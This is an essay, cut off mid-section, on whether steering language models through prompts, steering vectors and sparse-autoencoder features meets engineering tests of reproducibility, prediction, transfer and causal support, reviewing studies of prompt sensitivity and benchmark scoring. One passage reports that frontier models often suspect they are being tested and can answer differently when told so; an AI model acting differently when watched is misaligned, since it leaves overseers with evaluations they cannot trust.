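# What would make steering language model behavior an engineering science

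## Three ways of steering a language model and four tests of an engineering science

Steering a large language model, a program that continues text, means changing what it writes without retraining it. People do this in three ways. They reword the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers. They add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations while it runs. Or they find a direction in those calculations that someone has labelled with a concept, such as "informal speech", and strengthen or weaken it. Each method can work, sometimes strikingly well. It is much less clear how well people understand steering: whether someone else could repeat a result, whether anyone could have predicted its size, whether it would hold in a different model, and whether anyone can explain why it happens.

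### From tokens to probabilities

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every entry in that vocabulary it then computes the probability that this entry comes next. Software picks one entry, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and the reply ends when the draw lands on a special end marker. In this sense, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) sets out, a model defines a probability distribution over whole strings of text. The probability of a reply is the product of its steps:

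P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model computes the probabilities from the tokens through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. Each layer then adds corrections to these lists. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network transforms the list at each position separately. An activation, written h below, is the list the model has computed for one token at one layer. In current models it typically has thousands of entries, so we can think of it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and of a vector as a direction in that space.

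Information in this stack flows only from left to right. *Steering LLMs?* gives the example of a pair of sentences that both begin with "The bar", one about when it closes and the other about the metal it consists of. The model has the same activation at "bar" in both, because the words that settle the meaning come later. Only the activations at later tokens, which can draw on "bar", can reflect whether it is a pub or a rod. For the same reason, changing the activation at one token affects only that token and later ones.

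After the last layer the model compares the final activation with a stored vector wᵢ for every vocabulary entry i. The comparison gives each entry a raw score, its logit: zᵢ = wᵢ · h. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a language model has only two possible continuations, "can't" with a logit of 2 and "cannot" with a logit of 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Raising the logit of "cannot" by 2 swaps the two probabilities. Every steering method must ultimately produce this kind of shift.

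### One request, three places to act

Take an operator whose customer-service model writes "I can't do that, sorry" and who wants it to answer more formally.

The operator can write "Answer more formally" into the prompt. This adds tokens to the input but doesn't change how the model processes it. The model looks up the tokens' embeddings and runs every layer as usual, and attention carries the instruction forward to the positions where the model generates its reply. *Steering LLMs?* uses such a prompt to work a concept into a model's output, telling the model that it must always bring baseball into its responses. Prompt engineering means rewording such an instruction until it works best for one model and one task. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) distinguishes this from prompt science, which varies prompts systematically to test a falsifiable claim.

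With a steering vector, the operator leaves the prompt alone and changes an activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer, v is the steering vector, α is a number called the steering strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) defines the practice as adding such a vector at one or more layers and token positions while the model runs. The vector usually comes from a subtraction. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) averages a model's activations over texts in the target style and, at each layer, subtracts the average over texts in contrasting styles. For the operator, that would mean subtracting the average for casual replies from the average for formal ones. The best-known version of this method is contrastive activation addition (CAA). The subtraction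 can also use a pair of prompts. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) pairs each test question with a copy that has the desired instruction appended.

The formula doesn't specify where to add the vector or what strength to use. The mean-centring experiments add it at a single layer and only at the final token, while the style-vector experiments add a vector at every layer. If v were added after the last layer, each logit would change by exactly α(wᵢ · v), so doubling α would double the shift (leaving aside a rescaling step that most models apply at that point). If v is added earlier, the remaining layers transform the sum, and the resulting shift is far from proportional to α. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) gives sample outputs for a "formal" vector at different strengths. At 1.5 the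 model begins its reply "It is inappropriate for me to make such a suggestion". At 2 it writes "It is inadvisable for an individual to make such a presumption". At 4 the text becomes incoherent, with "Upon having having having having having having the occasion". The rise in perplexity over a reply prompted with examples, used to measure how unnatural the text is, goes from 47 to 55 and then to 1,751.

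Adding a steering vector seems to do more than insert an extra word into the prompt. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) tested this on GPT-2-XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019, by adding different vectors for the word "Anger" at layer 20. The ordinary steering vector, which had passed through all the layers up to the twentieth, had the most effect. A vector taken from just before layer 2 had less, and the raw embedding of the word had much less still. If steering amounted to inserting a word, the raw embedding should have been enough to make the output angry, so most of the steering vector's effect came from the model's processing of the word. This is evidence from one emotion in one small, old model, but it gives a reason to treat prompts and vectors as different interventions.

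A concept intervention uses the same sum, but the direction has a name. The direction usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A person or another language model labels each feature after looking at the texts on which it is active. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) uses features for informal register and tests six strengths from −150 to 100 in nine languages. To get a more formal answer, an operator adds these features with a negative strength. A researcher can also delete a direction from the activation, which is called ablation.

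Naming a direction adds a claim that can be wrong. Someone who turns down "informal register" claims both that formal text tends to follow and that the direction represents informality, while adding an unnamed vector involves only the first claim. The choice of label also affects how well steering works. *Steering LLMs?* reports that SAEs steer substantially better than earlier work had found when their labels come from labelled datasets instead of a language model's descriptions.

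### The charge of alchemy

All of these methods came from trial and error, and critics have faulted machine learning as a whole for relying on it. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi accepted a "test of time" award, shared with Ben Recht, at NIPS, the field's main conference. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he said in his speech that machine learning had become "alchemy" because it relied more and more on tricks that work well in practice but are very poorly understood.

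Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. He replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineers' inventions have almost always come before the theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before flight aerodynamics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous. By his account, researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that training them would converge.

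LeCun's history is hard to dispute, but it answers a demand for theory, which is not quite what Rahimi and Recht had asked for. In a follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they wrote that they had not meant "alchemy" as a pejorative and that rigor, for them, meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments that explain a puzzling system, as in experimental physics. They objected to empirical work that had been reduced to beating benchmarks or trying things until something works, and they called "because it worked" "a justification of last resort".

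Critics level the same insult at prompting. Holtzman and Tan call this a category error because, in their view, it confuses the search for a good prompt, which often involves no claim, with experiments on how models respond to language. Their example of a proper claim is that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. This claim can turn out false, so it belongs to science even though the experimenter never looks inside the model. That seems right, but falsifiability isn't enough for engineering, where people also want to know how much accuracy will improve and on which models.

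### What engineers know

Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has spent decades asking when software work deserves to be called engineering. In *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, she compares it with bridge building. The Romans progressed by failure and repair and did not deliberately use mathematics to set size or shape, yet their construction methods lasted until the nineteenth century. A long commercial stage followed, with wider spans, new materials and rules of thumb about proportions. Good theories of statics and of the strength of materials existed by about 1700 and tables of material properties by 1750, but formal analysis of a bridge structure came only by 1850, three years after the Dee Bridge disaster. Shaw writes that engineering lets ordinary people do things "that formerly required virtuosos". Pennsylvania's transport department,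 for example, now requires the use of its own software for simple bridges. The program covers spans from 18 to 200 feet and takes the engineer from the problem statement to the drawings.

Engineering is usually defined as applying scientific knowledge to practical problems. Shaw replaces "scientific" with "codified", which means that someone has written the knowledge down in a form others can use. Science often arises from writing it down. Her marks of an engineering discipline include reference materials that make experience available and the condition that "analysis of design predicts properties of implementation". Two NATO conferences made the phrase "software engineering" popular in 1968 and 1969, and by that standard Shaw treats it as having begun as an aspiration.

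Walter Vincenti spent seventeen years as an aeronautical researcher before he turned to history. His 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* argues that technology is "an autonomous body of knowledge" (quoted in Schmidt 2008). Vincenti sorted this knowledge into six categories: fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations, and design instrumentalities, which are the ways of thinking and judging that designers rely on. Only some of this knowledge comes from science. For instance, William Durand and Everett Lesley at Stanford had no adequate theory of propellers, so from 1916 to 1926 they tested families of propellers, varying one dimension after another and recording the results. A researcher who sweeps α over a range of values and tabulates the output is doing much the same thing. *Methods as a form of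 engineering knowledge* objects that the six categories have no good place for methods, meaning explicit how-to knowledge of procedures. This gap matters here because much of what people currently know about steering is knowledge of this kind.

Vincenti (2001), *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, also gives an unusually clear account of how engineers find out whether a theory is useful. In January 1946, Allen Puckett of Caltech published calculations suggesting that designers could reduce the drag on triangular wings at supersonic speed by moving the wing's thickest line forward. Vincenti's group at the Ames laboratory in California built two such wings, with the thickest line 20% and 50% of the way back, and tested them in a wind tunnel. The wing with the thickest line farther forward had higher drag, contrary to the prediction.

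Puckett's theory treated air as frictionless, so the group suspected friction, which depends on whether the thin layer of air next to the wing flows smoothly or turbulently. They spent about a month adapting a British technique to check. They coated the wings with a mixture that was mainly glycerin, ran the tunnel for up to twenty minutes, and dusted the surface with talcum powder, which stuck only where the air had flowed smoothly and the coating, evaporating slowly, was still wet. Smooth flow covered about three quarters of one wing but only a quarter of the wing with the forward ridge. The shape that reduced the pressure drag had also made more of the flow turbulent, which increased the friction. The drag readings were enough to reject the prediction, but the group needed a separate measurement of the airflow to explain why it failed.

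Vincenti calls this kind of work engineering science. Researchers use theory and controlled experiments, much as scientists do, but they choose their questions based on what designers need to know.

### The four tests

We can draw four tests for any steering method from Shaw and Vincenti, though neither offers a checklist and their examples are about steel and air.

*What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) defines **reproducibility** as the ability to replicate results under the same conditions as the original experiment. For the operator's prompt, those conditions include the exact wording, any examples or system instructions around it, the settings for the random draw, and the precise version of the model, which companies such as OpenAI and Google replace every few months. For a steering vector, they also include the example texts, the layer, the token positions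 and the strength, and for a concept intervention, the dictionary and the identity of the feature. Because the draw is random, two runs under identical conditions can produce different sentences, so a replication should match the average effect and its spread.

**Predictive power.** This is Shaw's condition that analysis should predict how the finished thing behaves. The "formal" vector was observed to produce stately prose at 2 and gibberish at 4. Predicting this would have meant estimating roughly where between those values the text would break down, before anyone ran the model. Predictions also vary in how specific they are. "This will make replies more formal" is less specific, and easier to get right, than "this will remove nine contractions in ten and leave the facts alone".

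**Transfer.** A result transfers if it holds on a model other than the one where researchers found it. Whether it does depends on what is supposed to carry over. An operator can paste a prompt into any model, though it may not work there. A vector with 4,096 entries cannot be added to an activation with 5,120, but researchers can reuse the method for making the vector on the other model, and a general law relating steering strength to effect might also hold there. Vincenti's example is the Britannia Bridge, which British engineers designed in the 1840s as a pair of huge iron tubes for trains to run through. He told *Invention & Technology* in "What Engineers Know" that few others built such a bridge, and that it used more material than it should have. But the tests taught its designers how thin iron walls buckle, and engineers later used that knowledge in cranes, ships' hulls and eventually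 aircraft.

**Causal support.** Steering experiments can support three different claims about causes. Writers often conflate these claims, so it helps to name them.

The *output claim* is that the intervention changes what the model writes. To support it, a researcher compares replies with and without the intervention, with all else unchanged. A null model, such as a random vector of the same length as v, makes the comparison stricter. If the random vector also removes contractions, the formal examples had little to do with the change.

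The *concept claim* says that the output changes because the intervention changed the concept in its name. This is harder to establish, because changing something else can produce the same output. If the formal examples were longer than the casual ones, v may carry length as well as formality. *A Universal Vibe?* considered the possibility that its features switched the model into another language instead of changing its register, and ran automatic language identification on all the steered text. About 90% of the text stayed in the intended language, the share was highest when steering towards formality, and most of the lapses were into English. This is reasonably good evidence against that explanation, but any other would need its own check. A feature's label may also name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis", as the subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*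 (2026) puts it. For example, a feature can be active whenever text is informal without making text informal.

The *natural-use claim* is that the model relies on this concept when nobody is steering it. Steering can push an activation far outside the range it reaches in ordinary use, and a formal reply produced that way is weak evidence of how the model writes formal letters by itself. A better test would be to ask the unsteered model for a formal letter, check whether the direction is active, then ablate it and see whether the letter loses its formality but is otherwise intact.

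A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, because people can use a rule long before they can explain it. Medieval masons sized the buttresses of an arch with a length of rope and a rule of proportion, and Hammack (2021) says that the rule kept buildings stable for centuries without even the simplest calculation. The rule was reliable but had no theory behind it. It also falls short of Shaw's standard, because it was the private knowledge of head masons, who passed it on by word of mouth. Puckett's theory, by contrast, explained one part of the drag but put the two wings in the wrong order.

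An operator who only wants fewer contractions does not need to know why a prompt works, as long as it gives the same result every week on the model in use. A researcher who monitors an internal direction to learn what a model is doing without intervention needs to know that the model uses that direction on its own (the natural-use claim). Successful steering does not establish this, even when repeated many times.

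## Experiments that change the wording and layout of prompts

The basic experiment on prompts keeps the task fixed and varies something that should not matter. A researcher takes several hundred questions with known answers, writes the same instruction in several equivalent ways, runs the model on every version and compares the scores. The questions and the model stay the same, so a difference in scores must come from the wording or layout, apart from the randomness of the draw, which researchers can largely remove by always taking the most probable token. How much the scores move is the model's prompt sensitivity. The usual measure is the spread, where A(pᵢ) is the model's accuracy under prompt pᵢ:

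spread = maxᵢ A(pᵢ) − minᵢ A(pᵢ)

A model that scores 62%, 65% and 70% under three layouts has a spread of 8 points. Testing a fourth layout can increase the spread but never reduce it, so a study with 300 layouts will tend to report larger spreads than a study with ten.

### FormatSpread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied layout alone. They wrote a grammar that divides a prompt into fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Another string joins the fields. The grammar can change the separators, put the descriptors in capitals, number the answer options with letters or Roman numerals, and wrap those in round or square brackets. It never replaces a descriptor with another word, so the researchers can treat all the resulting formats as equivalent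 in meaning. They also kept the solved examples in each prompt, and their order, the same throughout, because these affect the answers too.

Even this small grammar produces too many formats to test in full. FormatSpread therefore treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is one machine. The tool keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy, which narrows as results accumulate. In every round, it draws one value from each distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, runs it on a small batch of new questions and updates that format's distribution. Formats that do badly early on get few further tests. The tool uses half of its allotted evaluations to find the best format and the other half to find the worst, starting the second search from the results of the first.

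The experiment covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, so large gaps were not rare. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. Sensitivity to format persisted in larger models, with more solved examples, and after training on instructions.

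Layout also affected which model scored higher. Sclar and colleagues compared two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model beat the other by at least two points under one format, the other won by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A format's score on one model correlated only weakly with its score on another, so a leaderboard that uses the same layout for every model favors some of them by accident.

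### Remedies, and what remains in stronger models

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test on 52 tasks and eight small open models. It also compared several remedies against ordinary prompting with two solved examples.

The best of these methods was batch calibration. It takes the log-probability the model gives to each possible answer and subtracts that answer's average over a batch of questions. If a layout makes the model lean towards "yes" on every question, the subtraction removes the lean. Batch calibration significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models, raised accuracy on all eight, and added almost no computation. However, it relies on the answers being fairly evenly distributed. On test sets built so that 90% of the questions had the same answer, its performance dropped more than any other method's, because it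 removed a lean towards the answer that was usually correct.

Averaging the model's probabilities over several formats reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could drag down the average. Fine-tuning on examples in many layouts made the models considerably more accurate but reduced the spread on just one of the eight. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) suggests a reason. When a model trains on several phrasings of one task, at least two of them push 57% of the trainable parameters in opposite directions, so part of the training signal cancels out. Sadrieh's method resolves these conflicts before each update. In fully fine-tuned models, it nearly halved the variance on individual examples with little loss of accuracy.

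Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two much larger models on ten of the 52 tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On single tasks, the larger models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points. Running each question in several formats and taking a majority vote reduced the average to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Voting uses only the models' answers, so it works on models available only through a company's interface, but each extra format requires another run.

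In the widest recent test, *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, split words, stray quotation marks, personas and paraphrases to questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They checked samples with a language model and, for the riskiest changes, three human annotators, and found that 99.8% of the cases kept all the information needed to answer. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, under the worst version of each type of change, averaged over the benchmarks.

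| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged text lowered the scores of every model, large or small. Stray characters mainly hurt the open models. Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by less than a point, but GPT-5's fell by almost six. GPT-5 was run with as little internal reasoning as possible, so it would probably do better in normal use. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, including cases where only two neighboring models swapped places.

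Romanou and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt and how much from some questions being harder than others. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(Y) = Var(average score of each question) + average over questions of Var(Y across versions)

where the second term is the part due to the prompts. Suppose a test has two questions, and a model gets the first right in every version and the second right in half of them. The question averages are 1 and 0.5, so the first term is 0.0625. The second is the mean of 0 and 0.25, or 0.125. Two thirds of the variance then comes from the prompts, even though the model answers correctly 75% of the time. In the actual data the prompts' share was around half for most open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These are upper bounds, because the authors ran each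 version once and could not separate out run-to-run randomness. As the example shows, a large share does not have to mean a large loss of accuracy.

Prompt wording seemed to matter less in other results from 2026. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: the bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an order to reply with one letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Ku also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a difference of more than two points, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all of them. Passing is better evidence of stability than finding no significant difference, but a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. Two small models that scored around 60% also showed no significant effect of the prompt,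 but they failed every equivalence test. On a separate exam of 77 questions, one of these two had scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts, a significant difference that did not appear in the larger set. A prompt comparison on a few dozen questions can easily produce an effect of this size by chance.

*CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems in combinatorics, required a model to solve the same problem in two wordings. GPT-5.5's joint score was only 0.76% below its score on the original wording, while the gap was clearly larger for three weaker models. But *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a failure in GPT-5.4 on a yes-or-no legal task where about half the correct answers are yes. Under the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes solved examples, the model answered yes 98.7% of the time. With a simpler prompt, it answered yes 45.5% of the time and got 93% of the questions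 right. Strong models therefore seem fairly stable on average, but they can still fail badly on particular combinations of task and prompt.

### Whether the answers change or only the marks

All these scores depend on a rule for deciding whether an answer is right. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from these rules. In one example, the reference answer to a question about a story is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". The standard scorer counts shared words, and only one of the two matches, so the correct answer gets 0.5. If the model writes "50 years" under a different template, the score rises to 1, and the template appears to have improved the model's comprehension.

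The usual scoring method for multiple-choice tests often compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and counts the highest as the model's choice, without using a written reply. One of the 12 templates in this study includes an instruction to begin the answer with "I have chosen option" and then give the choice. A model that follows this instruction will put most of its probability on the word "I", and the small probabilities left for the option letters may be a poor guide to which option it would have named.

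Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks. They scored the results with these conventional rules where they could, and then with an LLM judge, a language model that is given the question and decides whether the reply matches the reference answer. With the judge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to about half a point on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They also ranked four open models under each template, and the average rank correlation between pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

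ARC-Challenge was the most favorable case, however. For the same four models, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another set of science questions, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so at 0.50 the rankings still differ a fair amount between templates. A judge was unnecessary on mathematics problems, where the conventional scorer could recognize algebraically equal expressions. The correlation across templates was already 0.96 and did not change with a judge.

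*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that five small models scored between 71% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, but only between 10% and 20% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The paper's original scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or the start of its last line, and replies that reason first often put it elsewhere. Changing only the scorer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

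Seleznyov and colleagues found the opposite of what the science questions showed, which suggests that no single scoring method is to blame. The standard deviation for Gemma 2 9B was 1.5 points when they compared option probabilities and 16 points when they let the model write an answer and required an exact match. Their prompts included solved examples in the expected form, which may be why the probabilities were reliable there. A scoring method seems to work when the prompt leads the model to answer in the form that method requires.

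The most useful evidence on this dispute may be the part of Hua and colleagues' study that used no automatic scorer. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under every template. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and on GPQA this happened for 48% of the questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact. That is reasonable for average scores, since a template that loses some questions and gains others can leave the average unchanged, but it is harder to accept for single answers. Sadrieh found the same pattern in four other models, where the interaction between a template and a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples, and a single template was rarely the best or worst on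 all of them. This variability matters less to a benchmark's publisher than to an operator whose customer asks one question and gets one answer.

### Judges have prompts too

A language model used as the scorer also reads a prompt, so its judgments may depend on how that prompt is worded. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) cite the argument about scoring artifacts and examine how much sensitivity the judge itself adds. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions with the same meaning. For example, one instruction is "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other is "Is the following statement accurate?", and both call for a yes or a no.

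A judge can also give different answers to identical prompts, so each instruction was issued twice. The measure is the rate of agreement between the two wordings minus the rate of agreement between identical repeats. For example, when Llama 3 8B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it always gave the same rating when the prompt was identical, but did so for only 67% of the summaries when the wording changed. The difference is −33 percentage points.

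Averaged over the judges that were consistent enough to measure, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant of two passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set two points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. After they accounted for similarities between judges from the same company, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded that threshold. Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, on which most disagreements were a single step. When they reduced the ratings to high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points.

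In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reports a larger effect from a much smaller test. Two OpenAI models compared a pair of responses for each of ten questions, 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts. The majority verdict changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. The test was hard because the responses were deliberately close in quality. When a model chooses each response about half the time, two batches of 20 trials can produce different majorities even with the same prompt.

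These results don't overturn the case for judges in question answering. The judges in both studies had to give an opinion without a reference answer, whereas the judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* had the easier job of deciding whether two answers meant the same thing. Its verdicts agreed closely with the students' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), and a second judge from another company produced almost the same rankings. On the story questions, where answers are freer, the kappa was only 0.67. *Flaw or Artifact?* does not report rewording the judge's instructions, so its results don't show how much a different judging prompt would have changed the scores. This omission matters more for experiments on style or tone, such as whether a reply became more formal, because these usually have no reference answer.

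### Testing with many prompts

If one prompt gives an arbitrary score, the natural remedy is to use several. According to Sadrieh, Mizrahi and colleagues argued for this multi-prompt evaluation in 2024. Their study covered 6.5 million test instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing the instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

Researchers then have to decide what to report. The average suits a comparison of models, the spread shows how far to trust any single score, and the worst case matters to an operator who cannot control how customers phrase things. In work by Cao and colleagues that Sadrieh also describes, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and about 45 percentage points higher with its best. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that researchers publish at least the exact template, the text generation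 settings, the rule for ordering items, the number of prompt variants and the way they combined the results. It also distinguishes two checks that people tend to confuse. Rerunning the same template tests whether the computation repeats, while changing the wording tests whether the measurement is robust.

Using more prompts doesn't show that they are equivalent. An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, which its authors withdrew after review, included a factuality template that reversed the meaning of yes and no, so every judge that understood both templates looked inconsistent. *JudgeSense* now checks automatically for this kind of error, but no independent person or model has confirmed that the current pairs ask for the same judgement. Researchers also choose the prompts in such a study, so an average over 12 prompts describes those 12 and gives only a rough idea of the results other users'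 prompts would produce.

### Knowing that wording matters without knowing why

Within these limits, the experiments support the claim that the wording changed the score if the change is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Comparing different scorers, or having people check the answers, can then show whether the model's answers changed or only their scores.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found that accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points when they moved the instruction and the list of labels ahead of the text, so that the text separated them from the request for an answer. Accuracy fell in all ten comparisons, which tested five small models on two sets of short texts to classify. The same change made little difference on two sets of longer reasoning questions. The researchers suggest that a single sentence cut off from its instruction could be something to continue as easily as something to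 classify, while a long question makes its own purpose clear. The design doesn't reveal what in the wording made the difference, and they say they did not test their explanation. It fits the results, but so might others, such as the model giving more weight to the text nearest the end of the prompt.

Researchers would need another experiment to tell whether ambiguity or distance from the instruction caused the drop in accuracy, much as Vincenti's group needed the glycerin coating to find out why the drag had risen. They could leave the instruction in its new place and put the sentence in quotation marks with the label "text to classify". Most of the lost accuracy should come back if ambiguity was the cause, but the quotation marks and label should help very little if it was distance.

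## Repeated trials of common prompting advice

An experiment that separates ambiguity from distance by changing only the prompt is an example of what Holtzman and Tan call prompt science. They regard it as behavioral science and rank it equally with work that looks inside the model. People train language models instead of programming them line by line, so researchers can't work out a model's behavior from a design and have to discover it, as biologists do with an unfamiliar organism. Researchers can probe a model of any size with language, which is the interface it was trained on. Changing the prompt is also a causal intervention, like deleting an internal component, but at a different level.

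As one example, Holtzman and Tan describe work by McCoy and colleagues on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A model could use shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with other values. This suggests that the skill came more from examples in the training data than from a general rule. Holtzman and Tan also consider models easier to study than people because models "do not suffer from observer effects". However, frontier models often suspect that they are being tested, as cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models they are being tested can change their answers.

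Holtzman and Tan reply to critics who point to prompt sensitivity that it makes prompt engineering harder but prompt science more powerful, because each unexpected change reveals something that influences the model. This is a good answer for researchers but less helpful to people who want advice, since advice has to work on questions and models that its author never tried. Holtzman and Tan's example of a falsifiable claim is about "let's think step by step", which is itself common advice. Other popular tips are to be polite, threaten the model, offer it money, and tell it that it is an expert.

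### One hundred runs of the same question

A group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested these tips in a series called Prompting Science Reports. The first report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level GPQA question set. The group asked each model every question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt was a plain request with a fixed answer format, and another left out the format. The other two kept the format but began with "Please answer" or "I order you to answer".

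When each question is run 100 times, a researcher must decide how many correct answers count as a pass. The group used three thresholds: all 100 correct, about as many errors as a person would make, and at least 51 correct. The models did best under the majority rule. Under the strictest rule, most conditions barely beat random guessing, according to the report. That comparison seems harsh, since someone guessing among four options would almost never be right 100 times in a row. But it shows how much a score depends on whether the user needs an answer that is usually right or always right.

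Over the whole set of questions, accuracy was about the same with "please" as with "I order". On single questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction. If the runs are independent, the standard error of each difference is at most about 7 points, so chance cannot explain the largest gaps. The group selected the ten largest gaps in each direction and did not correct the significance tests for that selection, which is a problem only for smaller gaps.

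A made-up test with four questions shows how effects this large can vanish from the average. The numbers are correct answers in 100 runs.

| Question | "Please" | "I order" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | +60 |
| B | 20 | 80 | −60 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The average effect is (60 − 60 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0, although the wording strongly affects half the questions. The majority rule also shows no difference, because the model passes two questions under either prompt (A and C with "please", B and C with "I order").

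An operator who knew the better wording for each question would score 65% instead of 50%, but they would have to predict the wording's effect on each new question. Trying both wordings a few times and keeping the one that scores higher isn't a fair test, because even two identical prompts would appear to produce a gain.

### Thinking step by step

The second Wharton report tested chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to reason step by step. It ran 25 trials per question, according to a list of published comparisons in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, ordinary models improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more. Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before replying, improved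 only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer.

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, found much the same in a larger test of eight prompting techniques on about 4,300 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. They ran each question once per setting, so they could measure average effects but not the swings on single questions that Wharton found. In eight models run without a reasoning mode, "Let me think step by step" raised accuracy by 4.4 points compared with asking for only the answer letter. Four other, more elaborate versions raised it by 3.9 to 4.7 points, and the differences among the five were not significant. In four models that reasoned by default, none of the five changed accuracy by more than about half a point.

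It would be easy to conclude that written reasoning no longer helps much. Ariel and colleagues show why that doesn't follow. The gain from chain of thought is a difference:

gain = accuracy with step-by-step reasoning − accuracy with a direct answer

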